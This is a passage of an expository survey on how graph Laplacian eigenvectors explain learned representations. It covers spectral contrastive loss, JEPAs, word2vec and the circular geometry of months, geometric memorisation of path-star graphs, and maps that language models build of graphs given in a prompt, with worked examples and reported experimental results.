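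HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, describe this training with an augmentation graph. Its nodes are all the altered images that could ever occur, and the weight of the edge between x and x′ is the probability that a random original yields this pair:

w(x, x′) = average over originals of P(x | original) · P(x′ | original)

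The edge between a crop of a cat and a crop of a dog has a weight of almost zero. Images of two very different French bulldogs may also share no edge, but a chain of images of intermediate bulldogs can connect them.

Suppose there are only three photographs and four possible copies. The first photograph turns into copy a or b, the second into b or c, and the third into c or d, with equal probability in each case. The edges a–b, b–c and c–d then each have weight 1/12, and every copy also has an edge to itself, because the program may produce the same copy twice. Apart from these loops, the graph is the four-node path again.

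### A loss that factorises the graph

HaoChen and colleagues propose the spectral contrastive loss:

L(f) = −2 · average of f(x)·f(x⁺) + average of (f(x)·f(x⁻))²

Here f(x) is the network's vector for x, x⁺ is another copy of the same original, and x⁻ is a copy of an independently drawn original. The first term pulls the vectors of a pair together, and the second pushes the vectors of unrelated copies towards being perpendicular.

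To see what minimises this loss, let w_x be the total edge weight of node x, which is also the probability of drawing x. The normalised adjacency matrix Ā has the entries w(x, x′)/√(w_x w_x′). Put √w_x · f(x) in row x of a matrix F, and compare FFᵀ with Ā entry by entry. The sum of the squared differences is

Σ [ w(x, x′)²/(w_x w_x′) − 2w(x, x′) f(x)·f(x′) + w_x w_x′ (f(x)·f(x′))² ]

The first term does not depend on the network. In the second, w(x, x′) is the probability of drawing x and x′ as two copies of one original, so this term is the first part of the loss. In the third, w_x w_x′ is the probability of drawing them independently, which gives the second part. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as finding the best approximation of Ā by a product FFᵀ, where F has k columns.

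By a classical theorem, the best approximation keeps the k largest eigenvalues of Ā and their eigenvectors. The same eigenvectors have the smallest eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, I − Ā, so the ideal network computes the smoothest signals on the graph. The network also scales each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, divides each copy's vector by √w_x, and may rotate the output. None of these changes affects which classes a linear classifier can separate.

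In the example with three photographs, Ā has eigenvalues 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. With k = 2, the ideal vectors for a, b, c and d are (1, 1.22), (1, 0.61), (1, −0.61) and (1, −1.22), up to a rotation. The second coordinate orders the copies along the path, even though no photograph yields both a and d.

The theory concerns the graph of all possible images. This graph is far too large to store, so the network has to learn a function that computes the graph's eigenvectors, and the theory relies on it to extrapolate from the training images. A graph built only from those images would not help, since two images in a dataset almost never share an altered copy.

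### From eigenvectors to a classifier

The main theorem bounds the error of the best linear classifier on the ideal network's vectors:

error ≤ constant · log factors · α/ρ²

The quantity α is the lowest possible error when guessing an original's class from one altered copy, so it measures how often the alterations destroy the label. The quantity ρ measures how well connected the graph is inside its clusters. When the graph is divided into k/2 parts (rounded down), each part sends some share of its edge weight to other parts, and ρ is the smallest that the largest of these shares can be across all such divisions.

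Suppose a dataset of cats and dogs contains 100 breeds, each a tight cluster with almost no edges to the others. Dividing the graph into 100 parts, one per breed, cuts almost no edges, but dividing it into 101 parts requires splitting a breed. So ρ becomes large, and the bound becomes useful, only when k is a little over 200, even though there are only two classes.

The proof bounds the error using the Dirichlet energy of a signal that is 1 on each altered image whose best guess is "dog" and 0 on the others. This energy is low when α is small, because two copies of one original rarely get different guesses. Per unit of squared length, any part of the signal outside the first k eigenvectors adds at least λ to this energy, where λ is the next eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian. With uniform node weights, the mean squared error of the best linear fit is therefore at most α/λ. If α is 0.001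 and λ is 0.05, it is at most 0.02. The proof then uses a version of Cheeger's inequality to replace λ with ρ².

HaoChen and colleagues trained image networks with their loss and compared them with networks trained by two popular methods, SimCLR and SimSiam. The table gives the linear classifier's accuracy in per cent after 800 passes through the data.

| Dataset | Spectral contrastive loss | SimCLR | SimSiam |
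|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.07 | 90.60 | 91.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.18 | 63.88 | 65.87 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.86 | 48.12 | 46.76 |

After 100 passes over the full ImageNet, a network trained with this loss reached 66.97% accuracy, while four other methods scored between 66.5% and 68.1%. The results depend on a setting that fixes the length of the vectors. With one value, the loss gave higher accuracy than both rival methods on all three smaller datasets, but with another it did worse than at least one of them on each dataset. The experiments show that the loss is practical, but good accuracy is not evidence that the networks' outputs are close to the graph's eigenvectors.

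### Why the architecture matters

The bound depends on the data and the loss, and it assumes only that the network can represent an ideal solution. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) argue in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* that such a bound leaves out much of why contrastive learning works.

Their argument starts with the case where no two originals share an altered copy. The graph then has one disconnected piece for each original, and the Laplacian eigenvalue 0 appears once for each piece. If k is smaller than the number of originals, many different sets of k eigenvectors minimise the loss equally well. Some of them separate cats from dogs, and others group the images at random. A bound based on the loss alone is the same for all of them.

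They illustrate this with artificial inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. The label depends on the first few coordinates, and the alteration shrinks all the others by the same random factor. The coordinates of an altered copy keep their signs, which identify the original, so no two originals share a copy.

| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal solution, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 100% |
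| Misleading solution, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 50% |
| Nonlinear network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Nonlinear network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear network | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear network had the highest loss and, among the trained networks, the best accuracy. It cannot compute most of the misleading solutions.

Real images may be close to this case. Saunshi and colleagues took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of the same class and trained a classifier to identify which one an altered copy came from. It was right more than 99.5% of the time on new copies. An error of 0.5% implies that the relevant gap between eigenvalues is at most about 0.01. The full version of HaoChen's bound divides the network's excess loss by the square of this gap, which multiplies the loss by at least 10,000. But the test does not show how much copies overlap in practice, because it used a finite set of images,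 and HaoChen and colleagues had already said that the graph of a finite set would be nearly empty.

A second experiment avoids this uncertainty by deliberately removing the overlap. Saunshi and colleagues added to each CIFAR-10 image a few pseudorandom pixels that identified the original in every altered copy. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer used these pixels to reach a very low loss, and their accuracy fell almost to chance. A ResNet did not use the pixels and still classified well, with a much higher loss. With SimCLR's full set of alterations and no added pixels, the three architectures behaved alike, so the choice of architecture matters most when the alterations are weak.

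In *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, HaoChen and Ma (2022) accept the objection and revise the theory to count only the low-energy signals that the architecture can compute. If the network can express only m independent signals that are nearly constant within each cluster, then m output dimensions are enough for any task these signals solve, even if the graph has a huge number of clusters.

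Their example resembles Saunshi's, with d coordinates, s of which the alterations leave unchanged. If the label is one of these s coordinates, a linear network needs only s output dimensions. A network able to compute any function can minimise the loss and still fail to predict the label with up to 2^(d−1) output dimensions. For d = 20 and s = 3, the linear network needs 3 dimensions, while the other can fail with as many as 524,288.

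The revised theorem explains why a limited network can do better than an unlimited one, but it is hard to apply. It requires the output dimension to equal m exactly, since extra dimensions may fill with the wrong features, and nobody can list all the signals a deep network can compute. HaoChen and Ma did find evidence that a ResNet-18 can express only a small number of clusters on CIFAR-10. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when the data violate a diversity condition, contrastive training fails to recover the underlying geometry however much data there is, unless the architecture rules out the wrong solutions.

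### Joint-embedding models

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) also learn from pairs, by predicting the vector of one item from the vector of the other. They avoid collapse by controlling how the vectors are distributed, so they need no pairs of unrelated items. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) proves that an idealised JEPA learns the same eigenvectors.

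In their version, the prediction is simply the first vector itself, and the loss is the average squared distance between the two vectors of a pair. The outputs must have mean zero, unit variance in every coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. Let μ₁, μ₂ and so on be the eigenvalues of the normalised adjacency matrix in descending order, leaving out the first one, which belongs to the constant signal. The lowest possible loss is

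2(1 − μ₁) + 2(1 − μ₂) + … + 2(1 − μ_k)

and the corresponding eigenvectors reach it. If μ_k is strictly larger than μ_(k+1), every solution is a rotation of this one. For the three photographs and k = 1, the solution is (1.41, 0.71, −0.71, −1.41) or its mirror image, with a loss of 0.5.

The gap condition fails in Saunshi's case, where the eigenvalue 1 appears once for every original. The proof also assumes the network can be any function, which leaves the objection about architecture unresolved. The proof does not cover the learned predictors in JEPAs that serve as world models. For LeJEPA, a recent variant that pushes its outputs towards a Gaussian distribution, Balestriero and LeCun assume uniqueness without proving it.

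Their main interest is whether models of images and models of text learn the same representation. If both kinds of data describe the same finite set of situations, each description identifies its situation, and the training pairs link the same situations with the same probabilities, then training either model amounts to solving the same eigenvector problem. Given the eigenvalue gap, the two models' outputs at the optimum differ only by a rotation. If the pairs differ, the distance remaining after rotation is at most proportional to the difference between the two graphs' matrices divided by the eigenvalue gap. In 300 random simulated worlds, the actual distance never exceeded 18% of this bound.

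This suggests pairing two descriptions of one scene instead of two fragments of one description, because fragments also share accidental features such as wording. Experiments support this. Balestriero and LeCun scored text models by the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that are also its neighbours in DINOv2, an image model. A text JEPA trained on paired descriptions scored 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, while next-token prediction on the same texts took 900 million to reach 0.111. With more data, a JEPA with 109 million parameters reached 0.184, while a language model with 72 billion parameters scored 0.154.

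Even at the best score, the two models agree on fewer than two neighbours in ten, so their representations are far from identical up to a rotation. The test did not meet the theorem's conditions, because DINOv2 learned from crops of single photographs.

### Words that occur together

No comparable theorem exactly covers ordinary language models, which predict the next token. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (Zhang, 2025) derives an eigenvector problem for this training, but only after replacing the usual loss with a quadratic upper bound and rescaling the outputs. The link to eigenvectors is much closer for word embeddings, an older and simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector.

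Word2vec, the best-known example, learns from which words occur near each other. Let P_ij be the probability of finding words i and j together in a short stretch of text, and P_i and P_j their separate probabilities. The matrix

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

compares each pair with chance. The entry is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, 0.67 if they do so twice as often, and −2 if they never do. For pairs not too far from chance, M_ij is close to the logarithm of P_ij/(P_i P_j), which linguists call pointwise mutual information.

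Karkada, Simon and colleagues showed in 2025 that word2vec approximately minimises the squared difference between WWᵀ and M, where row i of W is the vector for word i. This is the same problem as in contrastive learning, with words as nodes and M in place of Ā. The word vectors are therefore built from the leading eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. Node2Vec applies word2vec to graphs by treating random walks as sentences.

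### Why the months form a circle

Researchers have found that language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a symmetry in text. How often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March occur together about as often as June and August.

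With this symmetry, the 12-by-12 block of M for the months is circulant, which means that each row is the row above shifted by one place. If C(d) is the entry for two months d apart, multiplying the block by a wave cos(θi) combines the neighbours on either side of month i in pairs:

C(d)·[cos(θ(i + d)) + cos(θ(i − d))] = 2C(d)·cos(θd)·cos(θi)

The result is the same wave multiplied by a number that does not depend on i. Every cosine that fits a whole number of cycles into the year is therefore an eigenvector, and the matching sine is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

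For example, suppose C(d) is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of distance. The constant eigenvector has eigenvalue 2.95, but it gives every month the same value and disappears when researchers subtract the average vector. The others are:

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Share of the variance between months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sine and cosine) | 1.98 | 44% |
| 2 (sine and cosine) | 0.98 | 22% |
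| 3 (sine and cosine) | 0.61 | 13% |
| 4 (sine and cosine) | 0.42 | 9% |
| 5 (sine and cosine) | 0.36 | 8% |
| 6 (one wave) | 0.33 | 4% |

On the leading pair of eigenvectors, month i has coordinates proportional to cos(30°·i) and sin(30°·i), which places the twelve months evenly around a circle. The other waves bend this circle into further dimensions. The hidden layer of the linear network trained on a ring of items had the same geometry for the same reason.

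Historical years form a line with two ends. If their co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the time between them, the eigenvectors are still waves, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles over the range of years. Plotted against each other, the two leading eigenvectors form an open arch, like the spectral embedding of the four-node path, and the higher ones add ripples to it.

The waves also explain why a linear probe, a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, can recover a date or a place from a model's representation. A sum of slow waves can approximate a straight line, and each faster wave improves the fit. For a one-dimensional sequence, the theory's bound on the squared error roughly halves when the number of waves doubles.

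### How well the prediction fits

Karkada and colleagues computed M for the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. They fitted an exponential curve to the entries for months and for years, and used it to derive the shapes that the word vectors should form. The vectors computed from the full matrix closely followed these shapes, and so did activations in Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model from Google. The comparison is mostly visual. The theory predicted the frequencies of the waves and their relative sizes correctly, but usually not their absolute size. One reason is that it assumes M has no negative eigenvalues, while the real matrix has about as many negative as positive ones.

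Most departures from the predicted shapes have identifiable causes. "May" sits in the wrong place among the word vectors because it is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the main directions. Gemma can use the surrounding words to tell the two meanings apart, and the arrangement of its month vectors became more circular from layer to layer. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which have unusually many Wikipedia articles. In Gemma, years with the same final digits have similar vectors because the model processes numbers digit by digit.

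For the 48 contiguous US states, they assumed that co-occurrence decreases with the distance between the states' centres and chose the two constants by eye. The leading eigenvectors of this model vary slowly across the map, and those of the word vectors look similar. The same holds for Gemma and for EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that turns whole texts into vectors, but in Gemma they first had to discard the strongest direction, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

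### Removing the months' co-occurrences

The circle can form without information from text that mentions two months together. Karkada and colleagues showed this by setting every entry of M for a pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together exactly as often as chance predicts. With 1,000-dimensional vectors, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products between their vectors came close to the original values of those entries.

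Other words carry the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". The circle reappeared when Karkada and colleagues used only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, but not when they replaced the seasonal words with the numbers "one" to "seventeen".

They explain this with a model in which each word is associated with a time of year, and words with nearby times occur together more often. The large eigenvalues of M then grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, and so do the gaps between eigenvalues for different frequencies. Deleting the entries for pairs of months changes only 144 numbers, so by the Davis-Kahan theorem it barely rotates the leading eigenvectors if there are enough seasonal words. The effect depends on using far fewer dimensions than there are words, since vectors with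 enough dimensions could reproduce the deleted entries as zeros.

The experiment changed a matrix directly, whereas deleting every sentence that mentions two months from a body of text would also change how often each month occurs with other words. Karkada and colleagues did not retrain a language model on altered text, so the evidence that co-occurrence shapes Gemma's circle is the circle's resemblance to the word vectors. Context can also make a language model depart from its stored geometry, for instance when a prompt puts the days of the week in a new order.

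## Graphs memorised in a model's weights

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found that networks trained on arbitrary links between items often arrange the items in space, in a layout close to a spectral embedding. We might expect a network to store each link separately, because the other links give no clues to it. For example, nobody can work out one country's capital from the capitals of other countries. The months of the year, by contrast, form a circle partly because many other words carry information about the seasons.

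### Finding a path from its last node

The main test uses a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from a central root, each ending in a leaf. The node labels are arbitrary, and the model learns one fixed graph from two kinds of training examples. In an edge example, the model receives a node and must output a neighbour. These examples cover every edge in both directions. In a path example, the model receives a leaf and must output the whole path from the root to that leaf. The model trains on path examples for 75% of the leaves and is tested on the rest, so it has seen every edge of the test paths but none of the full paths.

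The first step away from the root is the hard one, because the root may have 10,000 neighbours and only the leaf determines which is right. After that, each node has only one onward neighbour. The correct first node is four edges from the leaf in a path of six nodes, and eight edges from it in a path of ten.

| Where the graph is | Paths | Nodes per path, with the root | Nodes in total | Chance of guessing the first step |
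|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | 5,000 | 5 | 20,001 | 0.02% |
| In the weights | 10,000 | 6 | 50,001 | 0.01% |
| In the weights | 10,000 | 10 | 90,001 | 0.01% |
| In the prompt | 2 | 5 | 9 | 50% |
| In the prompt | 10 | 5 | 41 | 10% |
| In the prompt | 20 | 5 | 81 | 5% |

A 12-layer transformer and a Mamba model of similar size predicted unseen paths through memorised graphs of about 50,000 nodes with up to 100% accuracy. Mamba replaces attention with a running internal state. Both models also reached up to 100% when the loss counted only the first step, so they did not need a training signal from the later steps.

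When the prompt contained the graph, the transformer did no better than chance, even with nine nodes. Bachmann and Nagarajan, who designed the task in 2024, explained that the model fails because it sees the correct path up to the current node during training, so it quickly learns to copy the next node from the list of edges. It then learns nothing about the first step from the later ones. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) explains that to get the first step right, the model must find the target in the list, work out which path it belongs to, and trace the edges back to the centre.

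### A lookup table and a map

A network can store edges in at least two ways. In the first, which researchers call associative memory, every node u has an arbitrary vector e_u, and a weight matrix W holds the edges:

score(u, v) = e_uᵀ W e_v, with W = sum over edges of e_u e_vᵀ

If the vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, the score is 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs. A leaf and the first node on its path score 0, so the model would have to chain several lookups to connect them. Learning such a chain from its end result alone is hard, because a chain with one wrong link usually predicts the answer no better than a random guess. Theorists have proved this only for certain families of problems, but an experiment supports it here. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the node vectors at random values, the transformer failed the path-star task even after 50,000 passes through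 the data.

The alternative, which they call geometric memory, needs no separate table:

score(u, v) = x_u · x_v

Here training arranges the vectors so that their inner products reflect distance in the graph, even between nodes many edges apart. A spectral embedding does this, and we can calculate it for a path-star graph. With d paths, the smallest nonzero Laplacian eigenvalue has d − 1 independent eigenvectors, which together place each path on its own straight line from the root. For four paths with three nodes each beyond the root, the lines point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and the nodes sit at relative distances of 0.43, 0.78 and 0.97 from the root. The inner product of a leaf with the first node is 0.42 on its own path and −0.14 on any other path. Finding the first step towards a leaf therefore takes one comparison with each neighbour of the root instead of a chain of lookups.

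An exact version for 10,000 paths would need 9,999 dimensions, and the standard transformer had 384. But random directions in 384 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with cosines of about 0.05, which leaves enough room to keep the paths apart.

The leading eigenvectors carry this long-range information because they dominate the powers of the adjacency matrix A. The entry of Aᵏ for nodes i and j counts the routes of k steps between them. Aᵏ has the same eigenvectors as A, but each eigenvalue is raised to the power k, so the ratio of large eigenvalues to small ones grows with k. For example, the eigenvectors of a ring of 15 nodes, each also linked to itself, are waves around the ring. The waves with two and three cycles have eigenvalues 83% and 57% as large as that of the one-cycle wave in A, but only 15% and 0.4% as large in A¹⁰.

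In the trained models, the vectors of a leaf and of the first node on its path were closer together than those of nodes on different paths. Small graphs showed the same kind of structure. On a ring, for instance, similarity fell gradually with distance. These similarities are better evidence than the paper's three-dimensional plots because, as Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn, the plotting method can turn local closeness into an apparent global shape.

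### Explanations that fall short

Both kinds of memory fit the training data, so something else must determine which one the model learns. The geometry appeared even when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained on edges alone, without path examples. A model trained that way and then fine-tuned on paths reached high accuracy on unseen paths, although the accuracy usually collapsed soon afterwards.

The networks also have enough room for a lookup table. In small networks with random frozen vectors and one trainable matrix, training stored all the edges in the matrix. When the vectors were trainable, the same setup produced a geometry, even without weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training).

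A lookup table of a sparse graph does not take more space than a compact map of it. Listing the edges of the 50,001-node graph takes about 0.8 million bits, at 15.6 bits per edge, while a compact map takes about 1.7 million by the paper's rough formula.

The claim that the lookup table is easier to find has weaker support. Small networks stored the edges in a table within two steps of gradient descent, but took about 200 steps to form a geometry. However, the two-step result came from networks with frozen vectors and a learning rate of 0.1, and no geometry formed at that rate in the comparison. The experiment shows that a table is easy to learn when it is the only option, but it does not show that an ordinary network builds one first.

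The geometry also depends on how training starts. On a ring, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and no regularisation, a small network developed a weak geometry when the entries of its starting vectors had a standard deviation of 0.02. With a standard deviation of 1, it stored the edges as a pure lookup table. A higher learning rate, strong weight decay or dropout brought the geometry back. Small starting weights also led the two-layer linear networks to develop hidden layers that reflected the structure of the data, so the scale of the starting weights probably partly explains the geometry.

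### How Node2Vec loses its jagged eigenvectors

Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed all the layers between input and output to study the geometry by itself. This left a simple form of Node2Vec that learns only from direct neighbours. Each node i has one vector vᵢ, which serves as both input and output, and the probability of answering j when given i is proportional to exp(vᵢ · vⱼ). Without a separate matrix W, the model cannot store an ordinary lookup table.

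Let V hold the vectors as rows and P the model's probabilities. The correct probabilities are D⁻¹A, which divides them equally among a node's neighbours. One step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss changes V by ηCV, where

C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ

Training then proceeds as follows.

1. The starting vectors are random, long and nearly perpendicular, so each node's largest inner product by far is with itself. P is close to the identity matrix, and C is close to the negative of a graph Laplacian.
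2. Each step multiplies the part of V along an eigenvector of C by 1 + ηc, where c is its eigenvalue. Apart from the constant eigenvector, whose eigenvalue is about zero, all the eigenvalues are negative. Every other part shrinks, and the most jagged ones shrink fastest.
3. As the jagged parts disappear, the vectors of nearby nodes become more alike. The model moves probability from each node to its surroundings, and the eigenvalues of C rise.
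4. The eigenvalues of the smoothest eigenvectors reach zero first, so these parts stop shrinking. In the end, V contains only eigenvectors that C multiplies by zero. The update CV is then zero, and training stops.

The surviving eigenvectors are the Fiedler vector and a few others close to it in the spectrum. In the experiments, the embedding vectors had 100 dimensions, far more than the number of nodes, yet the model used only two of those dimensions for a ring or a grid. By contrast, in the squared-error problem that approximates word2vec, a model with enough dimensions recovers every eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, as Karkada and colleagues explain.

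Noroozizadeh and colleagues prove only the formula for the update. The rest is a partial argument supported by simulations on small graphs. They assume that all nodes have roughly the same degree and that converting inner products into probabilities leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, which they observed but could not explain. They do not show that the smoothest eigenvectors must reach zero first.

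### The ring as an exact case

For a ring, we can fill the main gap by using symmetry. If the starting vectors are exactly perpendicular and equally long, all nodes are equivalent and remain so throughout training, so the eigenvectors of all the matrices remain waves around the ring. We can then calculate a state in which training stops, which for 15 nodes is a circle with a squared radius of about 6.1.

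| Cycles around the ring | Eigenvalue of C at the start | Eigenvalue of C on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.66 | −0.06 |
| 3 | −1.38 | −0.29 |
| 7 | −3.96 | −2.01 |

The one-cycle waves that form the circle no longer change, and all the faster waves still shrink. The loss is a convex function of the inner products VVᵀ, so a solution with CV = 0 and no positive eigenvalue of C has the lowest loss that this kind of model can reach. The circle meets both conditions, so a wider model could not reach a lower loss. The result can be explained without assuming that gradient descent is biased toward low-dimensional solutions.

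Using the same vectors for input and output restricts the model, because VVᵀ cannot have negative eigenvalues. Even at the lowest possible loss, the model assigns a 40% probability to the node it started from, which is never a correct answer. This restriction qualifies the paper's claim that the low-dimensional geometry arises without any pressure from the architecture.

Deeper models can lower that probability by using eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. These vectors zigzag, placing neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. The geometry looks disorderly but still consists of the graph's eigenvectors. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues added examples in which a node is its own neighbour, most of the zigzagging disappeared.

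### From Node2Vec to transformers

Transformers arranged the small graphs less neatly than Node2Vec did. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that a transformer's memory mixes a map with a lookup table. Their analysis cannot test this because their simplified model has a map but no lookup table, and they know of no clear way to separate the two in a deep network.

On the large path-star graphs, the transformer also needed to be trained on edges in both directions. When trained only on edges leading away from the root, it failed to produce paths in either direction. When trained only on edges leading back, it could not produce paths from root to leaf, but it could produce some from leaf to root, which requires no planning. On small graphs, a geometry formed with edges in only one direction, so the reversed edges may help the model use the geometry rather than form it.

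All these tasks use meaningless symbols and models trained from scratch. On a harder graph, where every path keeps branching, accuracy was above chance but clearly lower when the test branches did not overlap with the training paths. Language adds difficulties because names may span several tokens and sentences can express a relation in many ways. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) notes that ordinary transformers have difficulty combining memorised facts over several steps.

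An attempt at independent reproduction has settled little so far. Poveda (2026, *Geometric Memory*) ran out of computing credits before testing the large graphs. On a graph with ten paths, *Geometric Memory Reproduction* reports about 60% path accuracy, but the model recalled only 6–12% of the edges, so this hardly tested reasoning over a memorised graph.

### Other accounts of stored facts

*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) links facts to a Laplacian more explicitly. Each entity and each relation has a vector, and a fact is correct when the source's vector plus the relation's vector equals the target's. Each fact becomes a row of a matrix, with 1 for the source and the relation and −1 for the target. When the transpose of this matrix is multiplied by the matrix itself, the entity part of the product is the Laplacian of the graph of facts. Each eigenvector of the full product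 describes a combination of the entity and relation vectors. The facts constrain the combinations with positive eigenvalues, while those with eigenvalue zero can change without affecting the training error. The theory can therefore identify which combined facts the training data determine. But it assumes that relations act by addition, whereas the path-star models had to learn their own arrangement.

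Lookup tables remain a serious explanation of how models store unrelated facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) constructs feedforward layers that store F facts using a number of parameters proportional to F log F, which is optimal up to a constant factor. It also shows that a one-layer transformer can use these layers. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) studies a single matrix acting on d-dimensional vectors. Relying partly on a conjecture, it derives that the maximum number of stored pairs, p, is reached when p log p is proportional to d².

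In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied how small transformers memorise several attributes of each person, such as birthplace and occupation. Each person's vector was approximately a sum of vectors for that person's attributes, and the feedforward layer selected the attribute needed to answer the question. When they replaced the facts and set the people's vectors to match, the model could answer questions about the new facts without further training of the feedforward layer, so that layer could not have been a table of the old facts. This is geometric storage in a narrower sense than in the path-star models, since each vector holds a person's own attributes and need not reflect distances across a graph.

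Their theory also suggests why success on path-star graphs may not carry over to chains of arbitrary facts. In a path-star graph, there is only one way back from a leaf. With R relations, a question that chains k of them can follow Rᵏ routes from each starting point. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a transformer answering without intermediate steps needs either a feedforward layer large enough to hold the whole table of facts or vectors large enough to hold the answers for nearly all these routes. With ten relations and chains of three, each vector would have to hold nearly 1,000 answers. If the model can write down the intermediate answers, each vector only needs to hold the ten answers that are one relation away.

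## Graphs described in a prompt

In the path-star experiments, a transformer found paths through a graph memorised in its weights but not through one in its prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues found in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) that large language models can nevertheless build a map of a graph that appears only in the prompt. In-context learning means picking up a pattern from the prompt without any change to the weights. Researchers disagree about whether the map helps the model or is a side effect of how attention works.

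### A map from a random walk

Park and colleagues placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid and linked horizontal and vertical neighbours. They generated a text by a random walk on the grid, so each word was a neighbour of the one before. They gave this text to Llama-3.1-8B without describing the grid. They also tested a hexagonal lattice of 30 words and a ring of 10 words, for which they used random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

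To locate each word in the model's activation space, they averaged the word's activations at one layer over the latest 50 tokens. They pooled 16 prompts, each starting at a different word, so each average covers about 50 occurrences of its word. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the overall mean and finds the directions along which the 16 averages differ most. Once the text was long enough, the averages at layer 26 of 32 formed the grid when plotted on the first two components.

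A spectral embedding gives the same picture. The smallest nonzero Laplacian eigenvalue of the grid, 0.586, has two independent eigenvectors. One varies only from column to column and the other only from row to row, and both repeat the Fiedler vector of the four-node path, so plotting one against the other reproduces the grid. The model's components had cosines of about 0.95 with these eigenvectors. The corresponding cosines were about 0.94 for the ring and 0.75 for the hexagonal lattice. Park and colleagues measured the ring at layer 10 because it was visible there, so that match does not hold for every layer.

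The model's grid was narrower at the edges than in the middle, which they attribute to the walk visiting the edges less often. But the spectral embedding of the four-node path already has narrower gaps at its ends, which explains part of the narrowing.

### Energy falls before accuracy rises

For vectors, the Dirichlet energy is the sum over edges of the squared distance between the vectors at each edge's two ends. As the text grew, the energy of the word averages fell, reaching its minimum shortly before accuracy (the total probability that the model gives to valid next words) began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues conclude that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict. The order of events is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that one causes the other.

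Low energy alone is weak evidence, because the energy is also zero if every word has the same vector. PCA shows the words in different places, so the model did not collapse this way. Later studies avoid the problem by dividing the energy by the sum of squared distances over all pairs of words, so shrinking all the distances by the same factor doesn't change the score. On the grid, 24 of the 120 pairs are linked, so unrelated vectors that are all equally far apart score 0.20, while the two-dimensional spectral embedding scores 0.037.

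Park and colleagues prove that minimising energy leads to a spectral embedding if something prevents collapse. The total energy is a sum over the singular directions of the word vectors, and each direction contributes its squared strength times the energy of its signal. If several directions must keep a minimum strength, and these minimums differ, the lowest-energy arrangement pairs the strongest direction with the smoothest signal, the next strongest with the next smoothest, and so on. The smoothest signal is constant and PCA removes it, so the first two principal components are the second and third eigenvectors of the Laplacian. The theorem doesn't explain why a language model would minimise this energy or keep these strengths.

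They also compared Llama with a simple copying rule that predicts perfectly for any word that has already appeared. For 50 words drawn at random, this rule would reach 87% accuracy after 100 words. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster. This rules out perfect copying after seeing a word once or twice, but a less reliable copying mechanism could still produce the curve. On large hexagonal lattices, Llama was less accurate than the copying rule.

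### Two rings at once

Words that already have strong relations to one another keep them when a prompt introduces new ones. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, as they do the months, and Park and colleagues placed the seven days in shuffled order on a new ring. At layer 21, the first two components still showed the usual order of the days, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. As the prompt grew longer, the energy on the new ring fell only in the third and fourth components, which indicates that the new ring came from the prompt.

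The model's predictions followed the calendar at first, but with enough text they followed the new ring. The directions with the most variance therefore did not match its behaviour. Anyone who plotted only the first two components would have concluded that the model had ignored the prompt.

To test whether the components affect predictions, Park and colleagues took the activation of the last word in the text, replaced its coordinates on the leading components with those of another word, and checked whether the model's top prediction was now a neighbour of that other word.

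| Change to the activation | Ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% |
| Two components replaced | 61% | 57% |
| Three components replaced | 77% | 68% |

The components influence predictions, but they may also carry information about which word is present, so changing them may work partly by making the model treat one word as another. Park and colleagues call the method rudimentary and the causal link incomplete.

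### Why smooth eigenvectors could win

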